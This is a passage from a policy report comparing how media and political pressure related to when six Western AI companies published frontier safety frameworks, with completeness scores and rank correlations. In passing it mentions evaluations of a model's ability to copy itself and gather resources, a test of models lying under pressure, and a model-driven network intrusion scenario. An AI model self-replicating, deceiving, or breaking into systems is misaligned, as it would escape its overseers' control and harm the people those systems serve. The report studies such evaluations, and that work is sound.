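Interest in AI rose quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) found that headlines about ChatGPT and AI in its sample rose from 748 in December 2022 to 2,716 in February 2023. Two published counts show which companies the coverage named, though neither spans all of 2023 and 2024.

The *2023 AI Media Landscape Report* (2023) by Cision, which sells software to public relations departments, covers English-language material from July 2022 to July 2023. It includes about 390,000 news articles and 145,000 items from public relations media, such as press releases. Twitter was mentioned most, followed by Google, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI came seventh and Amazon eighth, and Anthropic was not in the top fifteen.

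OpenAI's seventh place probably understates its exposure, because the count starts five months before ChatGPT existed and public relations material inflates the totals of older companies with large publicity departments. News articles made up 86% of OpenAI's mentions, the highest share of any company in the top fifteen. Five of the twelve events labeled on Cision's chart of news coverage over time directly concern OpenAI: the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Altman's testimony, an OpenAI statement on governing superintelligence, and a lawsuit over its use of data.

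The other count is academic and fits the period better, but it comes from Brazil. In *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) used software to identify the people and organisations named in 3,560 articles about AI that thirteen popular news outlets published between July 2023 and February 2024. OpenAI had 2,536 mentions, Google 2,465, Meta 804 and Amazon 577. Anthropic was not among the twenty most common names.

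Brazilian newspapers' coverage is a reasonable proxy for the international news agenda because it borrows so much from international news, although these newspapers put no direct pressure on a company in San Francisco. "The New York Times" was the most common four-word phrase in the sample, and BBC articles dominated one of the sample's topics.

A larger problem is that both studies count mentions, but the exposure measure should count criticism. The busiest day in the Brazilian sample was 13 July 2023, when 19 of 53 articles were about Google launching its chatbot Bard in the country. Google presumably welcomed that coverage. About two thirds of the articles dealt with business, work or new products, and only 8% were about elections and regulation (calculated from the published totals). Cision rated 9% of traditional news coverage as negative, and the leading subjects were jobs, art and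 privacy. Neither study breaks down criticism by company, so a ranking based on them measures attention rather than criticism.

### Brands, customers and regulators

OpenAI depended on a consumer brand more than any other AI company did. ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months of its release, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero*, and its name appeared more often in the Brazilian articles than OpenAI's. A scandal about ChatGPT would have threatened the company's main product. Google and Meta had far more users in total, but most came for search and social networks, so a chatbot scandal would have put much less of those companies' income at risk.

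Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, which are less likely to leave because of a headline but can ask detailed questions about safety before signing a contract. xAI sold Grok through subscriptions to Musk's social network X, whose advertisers had already shown they would leave over content they disliked. Amazon's brand was very valuable, but few of its shoppers would have associated it with advanced AI.

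All six companies employed many of their researchers in the United States or Britain and needed the goodwill of Western regulators. Unusually, Meta was already under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, as Blumenthal and Hawley reminded Zuckerberg. Otherwise, pressure through this channel differed much more between Western and Chinese companies than among the Western ones.

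### Companies that are hard to place

Anthropic was close to policymakers but almost unknown to the public. Even in 2025, it had 4% of company-level AI coverage, against 22% for OpenAI, according to Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026). But Amodei went to the White House in May 2023 and appeared before the Senate that July. Anthropic probably sought some of this political attention, because its leaders wanted to talk to politicians about severe risks. Its position in any ranking of political pressure would therefore partly reflect its founders' beliefs.

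Meta faced heavy scrutiny, but mostly over matters other than AI safety. NewsWhip's *Tech trends* (2023) found that articles about Meta drew more than 25 million likes, shares and other engagements in three months, the most of any large technology company, but that figure includes articles on every subject. In November 2023 a bipartisan group of senators demanded documents from Zuckerberg about harm to children on Facebook and Instagram (Senator Dick Durbin's office, *Durbin, Blumenthal, Bipartisan Group of Senators Demand Documents from Mark Zuckerberg*, 2023).

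Only attention to Meta's AI models should count, because Meta could not have relieved most of the pressure on it by publishing a safety framework. A policy on engineered pandemics would not satisfy a senator asking about teenagers' mental health. There is some case for counting the other pressure too, since Blumenthal signed both that letter and the one about LLaMA, and a company that legislators already distrust has more to lose from another scandal.

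Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter calling for a pause, and announced the company publicly in July. Because he had been putting pressure on other AI companies, he could expect accusations of hypocrisy if his own was careless. His name appeared 798 times in the Brazilian sample, almost as often as Meta's, but he also ran Tesla, SpaceX and X, and the count does not separate articles about xAI from articles about those companies. Miller describes him as representing X and Tesla at the first Senate forum. The clearest political demand about xAI's own product came in August 2024, when five American secretaries of state, who oversee elections, asked Musk to correct false information that Grok had given about ballots. How much pressure xAI faced therefore depends almost entirely on whether attention to Musk counts as attention to xAI.

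Amazon was prominent in AI news but not in the debate about AI risk. The White House left Amazon out of the May meeting, though it obtained promises from the company in July. Amazon was not represented at the eight later Senate forums. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their investments and partnerships, but the inquiry was about competition. Counting news mentions therefore overstates the pressure on Amazon to control dangerous models.

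### What Western pressure could reach in China

Baidu came fourteenth in Cision's list, so English-language coverage of AI mentioned it more often than it mentioned Anthropic. But media attention has little effect on a company whose customers, staff and regulators are mostly elsewhere. A Senate committee could not compel an executive in Beijing or Hangzhou to testify, and critical articles in American newspapers were unlikely to make many of Baidu's Chinese users leave.

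Western governments and investors had some influence over Chinese developers. Alibaba and Baidu had shares listed in New York, so they answered to American securities regulators and foreign shareholders. ByteDance had a large Western audience through TikTok, whose chief executive testified before a House committee in March 2023. In April 2024 Biden signed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban on the app. Chinese companies that wanted to sell cloud services or AI models abroad also had to win the trust of foreign customers. DeepSeek was the least exposed of the four, with no listed shares and little Western business or press coverage before January 2025.

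These measures were strong, but politicians used them for other purposes. The TikTok law addressed data and foreign influence over what Americans see. American limits on exports of advanced chips, which began in October 2022, were meant to slow China's progress in AI and its military uses. A threat can lead a company to publish a framework only if publishing would reduce the threat, and no policy on dangerous capabilities would have saved TikTok or restored Alibaba's access to the best chips. Counting only pressure that a framework could reduce, the Chinese developers faced much less from the West than any of the six Western companies did, except possibly Amazon.

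### Two rankings

The table lists the evidence by channel. The forum column covers the first forum, using the executives named above, and the later ones. "Not in top 20" refers to the Brazilian sample.

| Company | White House, May 2023 | Senate subcommittee, 2023 | Seats at Senate forums | Mentions in Brazilian AI news | Consumer AI brand | Main Western dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
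| OpenAI | Invited | Altman testified | 2 | 2,536 | Very strong | Subscribers, business customers |
| Google DeepMind (through Google) | Invited | None | 3 | 2,465 | Strong | Advertisers, regulators |
| Anthropic | Invited | Amodei testified | 1 | Not in top 20 | Weak | Business customers, staff |
| Meta | Not invited | Letter about LLaMA | 2 | 804 | Moderate | Advertisers, FTC |
| xAI | Not yet announced | None | 1 (Musk) | 798 (Musk) | Moderate, through X | Subscribers, X's advertisers |
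| Amazon | Not invited | None | 0 | 577 | Weak | Shoppers, cloud customers |
| Chinese developers | Not invited | None | 0 | Not in top 20 | Weak, apart from TikTok's general fame | Listed shares, apps, chips |

No published study supplies a ranking of these companies by exposure. The two below are this report's own.

| Rank | Media attention | Political attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
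| 2 | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
| 3 | Meta | Google DeepMind and Meta (tied) |
| 4 | xAI | |
| 5 | Amazon | xAI |
| 6 | Anthropic | Amazon |

The media ranking follows the Brazilian count. OpenAI and Google are too close to separate with confidence, and xAI would fall to the bottom with Anthropic if mentions of Musk were excluded.

The political ranking gives one point for the White House meeting, one for testimony or a letter before the Senate subcommittee, and one for each seat at a Senate forum. It excludes the forums on elections and "high impact" uses because they had little to do with severe risks. OpenAI scores four, Anthropic three, Google and Meta two each, xAI one and Amazon zero. If every forum were included, Google would tie with OpenAI, and Meta with Anthropic. Events outside the count do not settle the tie between Google and Meta, since Sunak met the head of Google DeepMind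 in May 2023 and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee in September.

The correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.4, where 1 means a complete match and 0 means no relationship. Anthropic accounts for almost all of the disagreement because it ranks last for media attention but second for political attention. Without Anthropic, the correlation would be about 0.97. Anthropic also published the first safety framework, so a researcher who chose a ranking after seeing the publication dates could make the pressure explanation look strong or weak.

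## When each company published a framework and how complete it was

To compare either ranking of pressure with what the companies did, we need to know when each company first published a safety framework and how complete it was. The dates are fairly easy to establish, but completeness is harder because three organisations have measured it in different ways and disagree about some of the companies.

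### Dates of first publication

The table counts calendar months from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Company | Framework | First published | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (beta) | December 2023 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 18 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | 27 |
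| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | 27 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | February 2025 | 27 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (final) | August 2025 | 33 |

Anthropic (2023) announced its policy first. OpenAI followed three months later and Google DeepMind five months after that. Meta, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the same month, nine months after Google DeepMind.

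The other six companies on METR's list published their frameworks between May 2024 and March 2025. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, an American start-up that builds AI for programmers, published theirs in the middle of 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT was released. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, followed in February 2025. The chip maker NVIDIA was probably last. An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, included xAI's draft but still listed NVIDIA among the companies that had promised a framework and not published one. By March 2025, METR listed frameworks from all twelve companies.

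Seven of the twelve companies published their first framework in February or March 2025, around the deadline in the Seoul commitments. The order within that group means little, since a difference of a week may reflect how long a company's legal review took. The dates are useful for distinguishing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from one another and from the rest, but not for distinguishing Meta from Amazon.

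OpenAI and xAI both labelled their first versions provisional, but OpenAI's beta contained working rules. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated the model's risk "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would develop it further only if that rating was "high" or lower. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) mostly described rules that the company intended to write. It gave its limits as "X%", with an example number in brackets, and left the choice of tests and thresholds to a future version. It also covered only future models.

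Strictly speaking, xAI adopted a framework in February 2025. But that document postponed setting its thresholds, which makes it close to a promise to publish a framework, so there is a good case for using August instead. xAI is last among the six companies with either date, though the February date puts it in a tie.

### Counting elements

The simplest measure of completeness is a checklist. METR looks for nine elements in each framework:

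- capability thresholds;
- security for the model's weights;
- safeguards on the model when the company releases it;
- conditions for halting release;
- conditions for halting development;
- tests designed to bring out the model's full abilities;
- a timetable for testing;
- internal or external oversight;
- a procedure for updating the framework.

In METR's December 2025 comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five, and Cohere four (counted from METR's lists of which companies have which element).

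Every company has release safeguards, some form of oversight and an updating procedure. Companies more often leave out elements that could burden them. Five do not commit to bringing out a model's full abilities in testing, and four, including Amazon and xAI, set no conditions for halting development. xAI also has no timetable for testing.

METR's list favours the companies that published first. In August 2024 METR identified the elements that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, and it later checked the other nine companies for the same elements. The first three were therefore almost certain to score nine. METR had also introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic's announcement of its policy thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for its help. The count thus partly measures how closely a framework resembles the earliest ones. Meta's score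 of nine is more informative than Anthropic's because Meta could have scored lower, but a company that copied the structure of an earlier framework would also score well.

The count also doesn't measure how firmly a company commits to each element. xAI (2025) gets the same credit for thresholds that it "may utilize" as OpenAI does for thresholds that require safeguards before release. The count leaves out exceptions too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk a model adds to that from competitors' models. Five of these six companies have a full score, although such a provision could let a company relax its rules after a rival's release, as OpenAI's does.

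The checklist is useful for studying adoption because METR applied it soon after most of the frameworks came out. In March 2025, Meta's and Amazon's frameworks each had eight elements, and xAI's draft had five. OpenAI's 2023 beta, which METR was still using, had all nine. The differences among these four companies were therefore present in the first versions of their frameworks.

### Scoring the commitments

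Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the same twelve companies in much more detail. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, and took their standards from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They used 65 criteria in four groups:

- *risk identification*, or how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm;
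- *risk analysis and evaluation*, or how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that it had reached the limit;
- *risk treatment*, or what it will do to keep the risk down;
- *risk governance*, or who makes the decisions and who checks them.

Each criterion gets a score from 0%, where the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, where its treatment is exemplary. Wording such as "we may consider" earns a lower score than "we will". The criteria within a group have different weights, but each group makes up a quarter of the total. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, which could be a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining such limits.

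Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20%, Amazon with 18% and xAI with 16%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low, but the researchers deliberately used a standard that industries have taken decades to reach. A company that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, which means that much of what a typical framework lacks is already in another company's framework.

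The scores for the four groups of criteria are more informative than the totals, because whether Anthropic or OpenAI has the more complete framework depends on how much weight governance deserves. Anthropic scored 49% for governance and OpenAI 35%, partly because Anthropic describes in detail an executive responsible for risk. The median score on that criterion was zero. On the other three groups combined, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29% (calculated from the published scores).

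xAI's scores were very uneven. It got 22% for risk identification, the same as Google DeepMind, largely because it set out concrete ways in which its models could contribute to harm. For risk treatment it got 5%, the lowest of all twelve. It described the dangers about as well as several of its competitors but committed to much less in response.

Scoring of this kind requires judgement. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and a second scored governance, then two others checked all 780 scores for consistency. The researchers published a reason for every score, so a company can see where it disagrees. They took each framework at face value and checked only whether it described a process, not whether the process was good. A company could score well for having thresholds even if it had set them too high to be triggered.

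### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert opinion to grade nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven specialists in AI safety and governance to do the grading. Not every specialist graded every area, and each could decide how much weight to give to the different parts. The institute then averaged their grades.

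For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Among the Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, each received a D-, and DeepSeek received an F, as did the French company Mistral. The report's overall grades cover much more than frameworks and can be quite different; xAI, for example, failed overall. The institute did not grade Amazon, because it chose companies mainly by the strength of their models.

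These grades are not an independent check on the scores by Stelling and colleagues. The panel did its own grading, but the institute took its framework indicators and the underlying evidence from SaferAI. The institute also organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training. Its grades are therefore a form of public pressure as well as a measurement, and a company may revise its framework to improve its grade.

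None of the three Chinese companies has published a framework. The institute explains that companies without one got credit only for signing safety commitments, and that the panel raised the grades of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai slightly because they have dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek signed the same Chinese commitments and still received a failing grade. All three would score zero on METR's checklist because they have no document to check. Alibaba Cloud's D- is only one step below xAI's D, the same gap as between Google DeepMind and Meta, so the grades alone don't show that xAI had published a framework and Alibaba Cloud had not.

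The panel also graded texts from different times. It considered April 2026 versions for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a new document from the same month for Meta. For xAI it used the August 2025 text, even though the company had a newer version dated 31 December 2025 (xAI, 2025). xAI issued another version on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026), after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.

The table puts the three measures side by side. A dash means that there is no result.

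| Company | Elements of 9, March 2025 | Elements of 9, December 2025 | Weighted score on 65 criteria | Panel grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 9 | 20% | C |
| Meta | 8 | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Amazon | 8 | 8 | 18% | – |
| xAI | 5 | 6 | 16% | D |
| G42 | 9 | 9 | 24% | – |
| Microsoft | 9 | 9 | 18% | – |
| NVIDIA | 3 | 5 | 16% | – |
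| Magic | 7 | 7 | 11% | – |
| Naver | 5 | 5 | 10% | – |
| Cohere | 3 | 4 | 8% | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | – | D- |
| Z.ai | – | – | – | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | F |

### Why the measures disagree

METR's count for December 2025 and the weighted scores rank the twelve companies with a framework similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (calculated from the table). But much of that agreement comes from companies such as Cohere and Naver, which score low on both. Four of the six Western developers in the comparison have all nine elements, so they tie on METR's count.

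The ratings differ most clearly on Meta and Google DeepMind. The two companies tie on METR's count, Meta leads by a point in the weighted scores, and the panel put Google DeepMind a step ahead. Stelling and colleagues mention a fourth result, from AI Lab Watch, a website that rated companies' safety practices. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The two frameworks have different strengths. Meta's framework begins with a catastrophic outcome, works out scenarios that could lead to it, and lists the abilities a model would need. In one scenario, a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta had the highest score of all twelve companies for this kind of reasoning, and it also made more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind leaves itself more discretion, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary",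 but it scored higher on risk treatment, 27% to Meta's 20%. The institute's panel also liked how it matches dangerous abilities to security levels devised by RAND, an American research organisation.

The panel noticed many of the same strengths and weaknesses. It also praised Meta's threat modelling, but criticised Meta for not disclosing its thresholds for chemical and biological risks and for giving its board no power over releases. It criticised Google DeepMind for leaving unclear who had the authority to stop a release. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much each strength and weakness should count, not about what the frameworks contain.

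Before rounding, Meta leads Google DeepMind by about three quarters of a percentage point, and small changes in weights or scores could reverse their order. If risk treatment made up 40% of the total and the other three groups 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21% (calculated from the published scores). Raising a company from 25% to 50% on one criterion of average weight adds about 0.4 points to its total, so two such changes would close the gap. By the same calculation, Meta would need about thirty such changes to catch up with OpenAI.

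AI Lab Watch's gap is much larger because the site also considered safety research and the reports that companies publish about their models, and Google DeepMind does well on both. These matter for judging how safe a company is, but they aren't part of its framework. The institute asked its panel to grade only frameworks, though experts who know a company's research may struggle to ignore it. Meta and Google DeepMind are best treated as tied.

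Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which then came third in SaferAI's assessment, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Its governance score, 38%, was second only to Anthropic's. This may not be favouritism, since METR also found all nine elements in the framework, and people who know the criteria well tend to write documents that satisfy them. But G42's rank is poor evidence of how much the company would have written on its own. G42 isn't among the six Western developers, so any bias in its favour doesn't affect their order.

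### What xAI wrote and what it did

All three measures mainly assess what companies have written. The case of xAI shows how much a company's conduct can differ from its framework, and how misleading a summary of the framework can be.

The February 2025 draft included example limits for scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. The example limit was 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists had averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best AI model then available had scored 35.4%. The limits applied to Grok's answers with its safeguards in place, so the example would have required Grok to be less helpful than an expert and much less helpful than a leading model without safeguards.

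xAI had said that it would revise the draft within three months. The deadline of 10 May passed without a new version, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, citing a watchdog group called The Midas Project. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports a model's test results and limitations. Stelling and colleagues treat this as a broken promise, because xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The only framework at the time was the draft, however, and since that covered only future models, xAI could argue that it did not yet apply.

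xAI's final framework is dated 20 August. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had removed the draft's capability thresholds, and that Grok 4 had scored above the draft's thresholds for cyberattack tests. xAI had not broken a limit, because the draft's numbers were only examples, but it declined to turn them into limits after releasing Grok 4.

The final text did contain numbers, but they were limits on how a model behaves, not capability thresholds. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from AI Lab Watch, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model knowingly makes false statements under pressure. The post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control, and that both thresholds are nearly meaningless. Even without accepting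 all of that, a limit of one lie in two seems lenient.

METR's count of the elements in xAI's safety framework rose from five to six between the draft and the final version. The final version added conditions for halting release and some form of oversight, but dropped the timetable for testing. METR still credited it with capability thresholds, even though xAI had removed the specific ones. The count can therefore rise even when a company weakens its commitments on capability thresholds, the most important element.

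A company's conduct can also improve without much effect on these measures. xAI published its first model card alongside its final framework and has continued to publish model cards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes how the company penalises harmful behaviour during training and how it tests for deception. xAI's failure with Grok 4 is good evidence of how it treated its draft framework in July 2025, but not of how it behaves now.

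A company may also take more precautions than it writes down, so an incomplete framework does not prove that it takes few. Lawyers have reason to discourage detailed public commitments, which can create liability, and neither METR nor Stelling and colleagues give credit for precautions that a company does not disclose.

### Differences that survive every measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first three frameworks, in that order and months apart. This is true under any reasonable way of counting drafts and betas. Meta, Amazon and xAI published later, and only xAI's position among those three depends on which version is counted.

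By every measure of completeness, Anthropic and OpenAI rank at least as high as the other four Western developers. Google DeepMind and Meta tie with them in METR's count but trail by at least 12 points in the weighted scores, a gap too large to come from a few debatable judgements. Extra time for revision does not fully explain the gap either, because Google DeepMind was on its third version by December 2025 and still scored about the same as Meta, which had published much later. Anthropic kept its position in 2026, when the panel gave it the best grade despite complaints that it had weakened its pledge to pause.

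xAI comes last among the six companies on every measure that includes it. Its distance from Meta is clear, but Amazon is only two elements and two percentage points ahead, and the institute's panel did not grade Amazon.

The order of Anthropic and OpenAI is not reliable, because it depends on ties in METR's count and on the weight given to governance. The order of Meta and Google DeepMind is not reliable either. Amazon is one element below both of them on METR's latest count and two or three points below them in the weighted scores, which is too little to support a separate rank. The six companies therefore fall into three groups by completeness: Anthropic and OpenAI at the top; Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon in the middle; and xAI at the bottom.

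## Whether the six Western companies adopted in order of pressure

The six Western companies published their safety frameworks roughly in order of the political pressure on them, but not in order of media attention. The rank correlation with adoption order is 0.83 for the political ranking and 0.03 for the media ranking. Most of the difference comes from Anthropic, which published first and which the two rankings place very differently. Both correlations are weak evidence because they cover only six companies, so what each company was doing and saying when it published matters a good deal.

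### The calculation

No published study has calculated these correlations, which are original to this report. The first company to publish a safety framework has an adoption rank of 1. Meta, Amazon and xAI all published in February 2025, so each is ranked 5, the average of fourth, fifth and sixth place. Google DeepMind and Meta are also tied in the political ranking, at 3.5 each.

With six companies, the average rank is 3.5. The table shows each company's distance from that average in brackets, and the last two columns show its distance for adoption multiplied by its distance for exposure. Companies that were exposed and early, or unexposed and late, raise the total, while those that were exposed and late, or unexposed and early, lower it.

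| Company | Adoption | Media | Political | Adoption × media | Adoption × political |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 (−1.5) | 1 (−2.5) | 1 (−2.5) | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Anthropic | 1 (−2.5) | 6 (+2.5) | 2 (−1.5) | −6.25 | 3.75 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 (−0.5) | 2 (−1.5) | 3.5 (0) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Meta | 5 (+1.5) | 3 (−0.5) | 3.5 (0) | −0.75 | 0 |
| xAI | 5 (+1.5) | 4 (+0.5) | 5 (+1.5) | 0.75 | 2.25 |
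| Amazon | 5 (+1.5) | 5 (+1.5) | 6 (+2.5) | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Total | | | | 0.5 | 13.5 |

The last step divides each total by a measure of how spread out the ranks are. The squared distances add up to 15.5 for adoption, 17.5 for media attention and 17 for political attention, so

**media: 0.5 ÷ √(15.5 × 17.5) = 0.03**

**political: 13.5 ÷ √(15.5 × 17) = 0.83**

Because of the tied ranks, the political correlation could not have exceeded 0.89 in any case.

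The correlation for political pressure depends on which events are counted. It rises to 0.89 without the Senate forums, to which companies may have been invited because of their own safety work. It falls to 0.63 if every forum is counted, including those on elections and "high impact" uses. Dating xAI's adoption to the final version of its framework, in August 2025, barely changes the correlation (0.81).

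Leaving out Anthropic would raise the media correlation from 0.03 to 0.89. One reason to leave it out is that Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, so newspapers could do it less harm. But this reason is much easier to think of after seeing the adoption dates, and dropping the one company that contradicts a theory will make almost any theory appear to fit the data well.

### How little six companies can prove

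The three late companies published within days of one another, so the data amount to three early adopters and three late ones. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if the early adopters were exactly the three most exposed companies, that match would arise by chance one time in twenty. That is exactly the threshold below which many researchers treat a result as statistically significant.

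Neither ranking matches the early adopters perfectly. Google DeepMind and Meta tie for third place in the political ranking, so two of the twenty possible sets of three early adopters would have fitted it equally well, and the probability of a match by luck is one in ten. The top three in the media ranking are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Two of these adopted early, and the probability of at least two doing so by luck is one in two.

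The order among the early adopters adds a little information. Of the 120 ways to fill the first three places, four fit the political ranking at least as well as the actual order. In those four, OpenAI and Anthropic take the first two places, in either order, and Google DeepMind or Meta comes third. The chance that a random order would fit this well is therefore one in thirty, or about one in nine with every forum included. A researcher who can choose between two rankings and several ways of counting forums is also more likely to find a good match.

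All these figures are calculated as if the companies decided independently, which they did not. Meta, Amazon and xAI had signed the same promise with the same deadline. In its framework, OpenAI acknowledged the Responsible Scaling Policies that others had already published.

Even if luck were ruled out, confounders would remain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, was founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined later. Of the six companies, only the three early adopters were founders, so founding membership matches early adoption better than either ranking of pressure does. Joining the Forum probably did not cause any company to write a framework. More likely, the founders already had something in common, such as very capable models or an interest in severe risks, that could also explain early adoption.

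Microsoft, a seventh company, fits neither pattern. It helped found the forum, its chief executive went to the White House in May 2023, and only Twitter and Google received more mentions in Cision's count. Yet it published its framework in February 2025, with the late group. It may have felt less need for one because it relied heavily on OpenAI's models and already shared with OpenAI a Deployment Safety Board that had to approve the release of the most capable ones. That is a reasonable exception to the pressure explanation, but with so few companies, allowing many exceptions would leave little evidence for it.

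### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's early publication fits the political ranking, and the timing allows for political influence. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, said that he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months and had written several drafts from scratch, while a co-founder had spent half their time on it. If those three months ended with publication on 19 September, the work began around mid-June, after the White House meeting in May, so the meeting could have prompted it. The promises to the White House in July and Amodei's Senate testimony came too late to have prompted the work, but they could have changed the text.

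The argument against pressure as the cause rests on where the idea came from and how much Anthropic promised. Amodei credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit from which METR grew. That organisation tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 to see whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, so people were working on the technical side of such policies before the hearings began. Anthropic also promised more than it needed to if it only wanted to satisfy the White House. It said it would not release a model at its third safety level if expert testers found any meaningful potential for catastrophic misuse, and contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", which means having people attack the model to find faults. It also accepted that it might have to pause training.

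Anthropic's stated reasons for adopting its policy were to manage the risks of increasingly capable models and to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to solve safety problems. A company that wanted the policy for its own sake would give roughly the same reasons. Political pressure may have led Anthropic to adopt the policy sooner, but it would be an odd main example of a company that pressure forced to act.

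OpenAI is a better example of adoption under pressure. It ranks first for both kinds of exposure, and it tied its framework to governments more than once. On 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, OpenAI (2023) announced in an update for the summit that it was developing a Preparedness Framework. The main reason it gave in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was that the study of catastrophic risks had "fallen far short of where we need to be". It added that the framework was "one more way" of meeting the voluntary commitments it had made in July.

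Those commitments cannot fully explain the timing, because Meta and Amazon made the same ones on the same day and took more than a year longer to publish a framework. Much of OpenAI's framework may have extended what it was already doing. The Deployment Safety Board it shared with Microsoft had reviewed GPT-4, and OpenAI noted that the board already had several features of a responsible scaling policy, including adversarial testing and a focus on the most capable systems.

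VentureBeat reported the December publication in the context of a different kind of pressure, the criticism that followed the firing and rehiring of Sam Altman. The crisis may have encouraged OpenAI to publish before the end of the year, but it can't have prompted the project, because the board fired Altman on 17 November, three weeks after OpenAI had announced that the framework was coming.

OpenAI's second place is only a minor problem for the pressure explanation. A three-month gap could easily come from drafting time, and OpenAI was larger and had just changed its board. The explanation has more trouble with the fact that a rival's policy appeared first. OpenAI mentioned such policies with approval and explained that it had not used the same name because a model's abilities can rise sharply through better algorithms, without any increase in scale. It had evidently studied its competitors'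 approach, and imitation would produce the same order of publication as pressure would.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

The most awkward pair for the political ranking is Google DeepMind and Meta. They have the same score, and they published nine months apart.

Google DeepMind released its framework on 17 May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) did not mention the summit in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. They wrote that severe risks were beyond the reach of present-day models but that the company wanted to be ready for them. They called the framework "exploratory" and expected to implement it fully by early 2025. Because the company faced no immediate danger and its plan was unfinished, it had little technical reason to publish that week, which suggests that the summit influenced the date. Dragan and colleagues also described the framework as following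 "Responsible Capability Scaling", the term the British government had used in urging companies to adopt such policies. But Google had another motive for choosing that term, since the obvious alternative was the name of a competitor's policy.

The framework's substance looks less like a response to politicians than its timing does. Google DeepMind had a dedicated Frontier Safety Team, which had built tests for dangerous abilities, tried them on the company's best models and published a paper about them. The company is unlikely to have done all this just to publish a blog post before a summit. Most plausibly, it was already moving towards a framework, and the summit determined when it made the framework public.

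Meta received a much more specific request, and much earlier. In a June 2023 letter, two senators asked Zuckerberg whether the company had a policy on when to withhold a model from the public. Meta answered that question in its framework, dated 3 February 2025 (Meta, 2025), twenty months after the letter. The delay is some evidence that direct pressure on a single company does not work quickly.

A defender of the pressure explanation can reply that Meta had more to lose than its rivals. A company that gives away a model's weights cannot add safeguards later, so a rule about when not to release a model threatened Meta's whole approach. On this view, Meta resisted strong pressure until it had signed a promise with a deadline. Meta's announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), partly supports this. It presented the framework as "in line with the commitment we made" at Seoul, and its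 next paragraph described the benefits of open models, which it called essential to American leadership in technology. Meta appears to have been defending its releases while publishing a policy that might restrict them.

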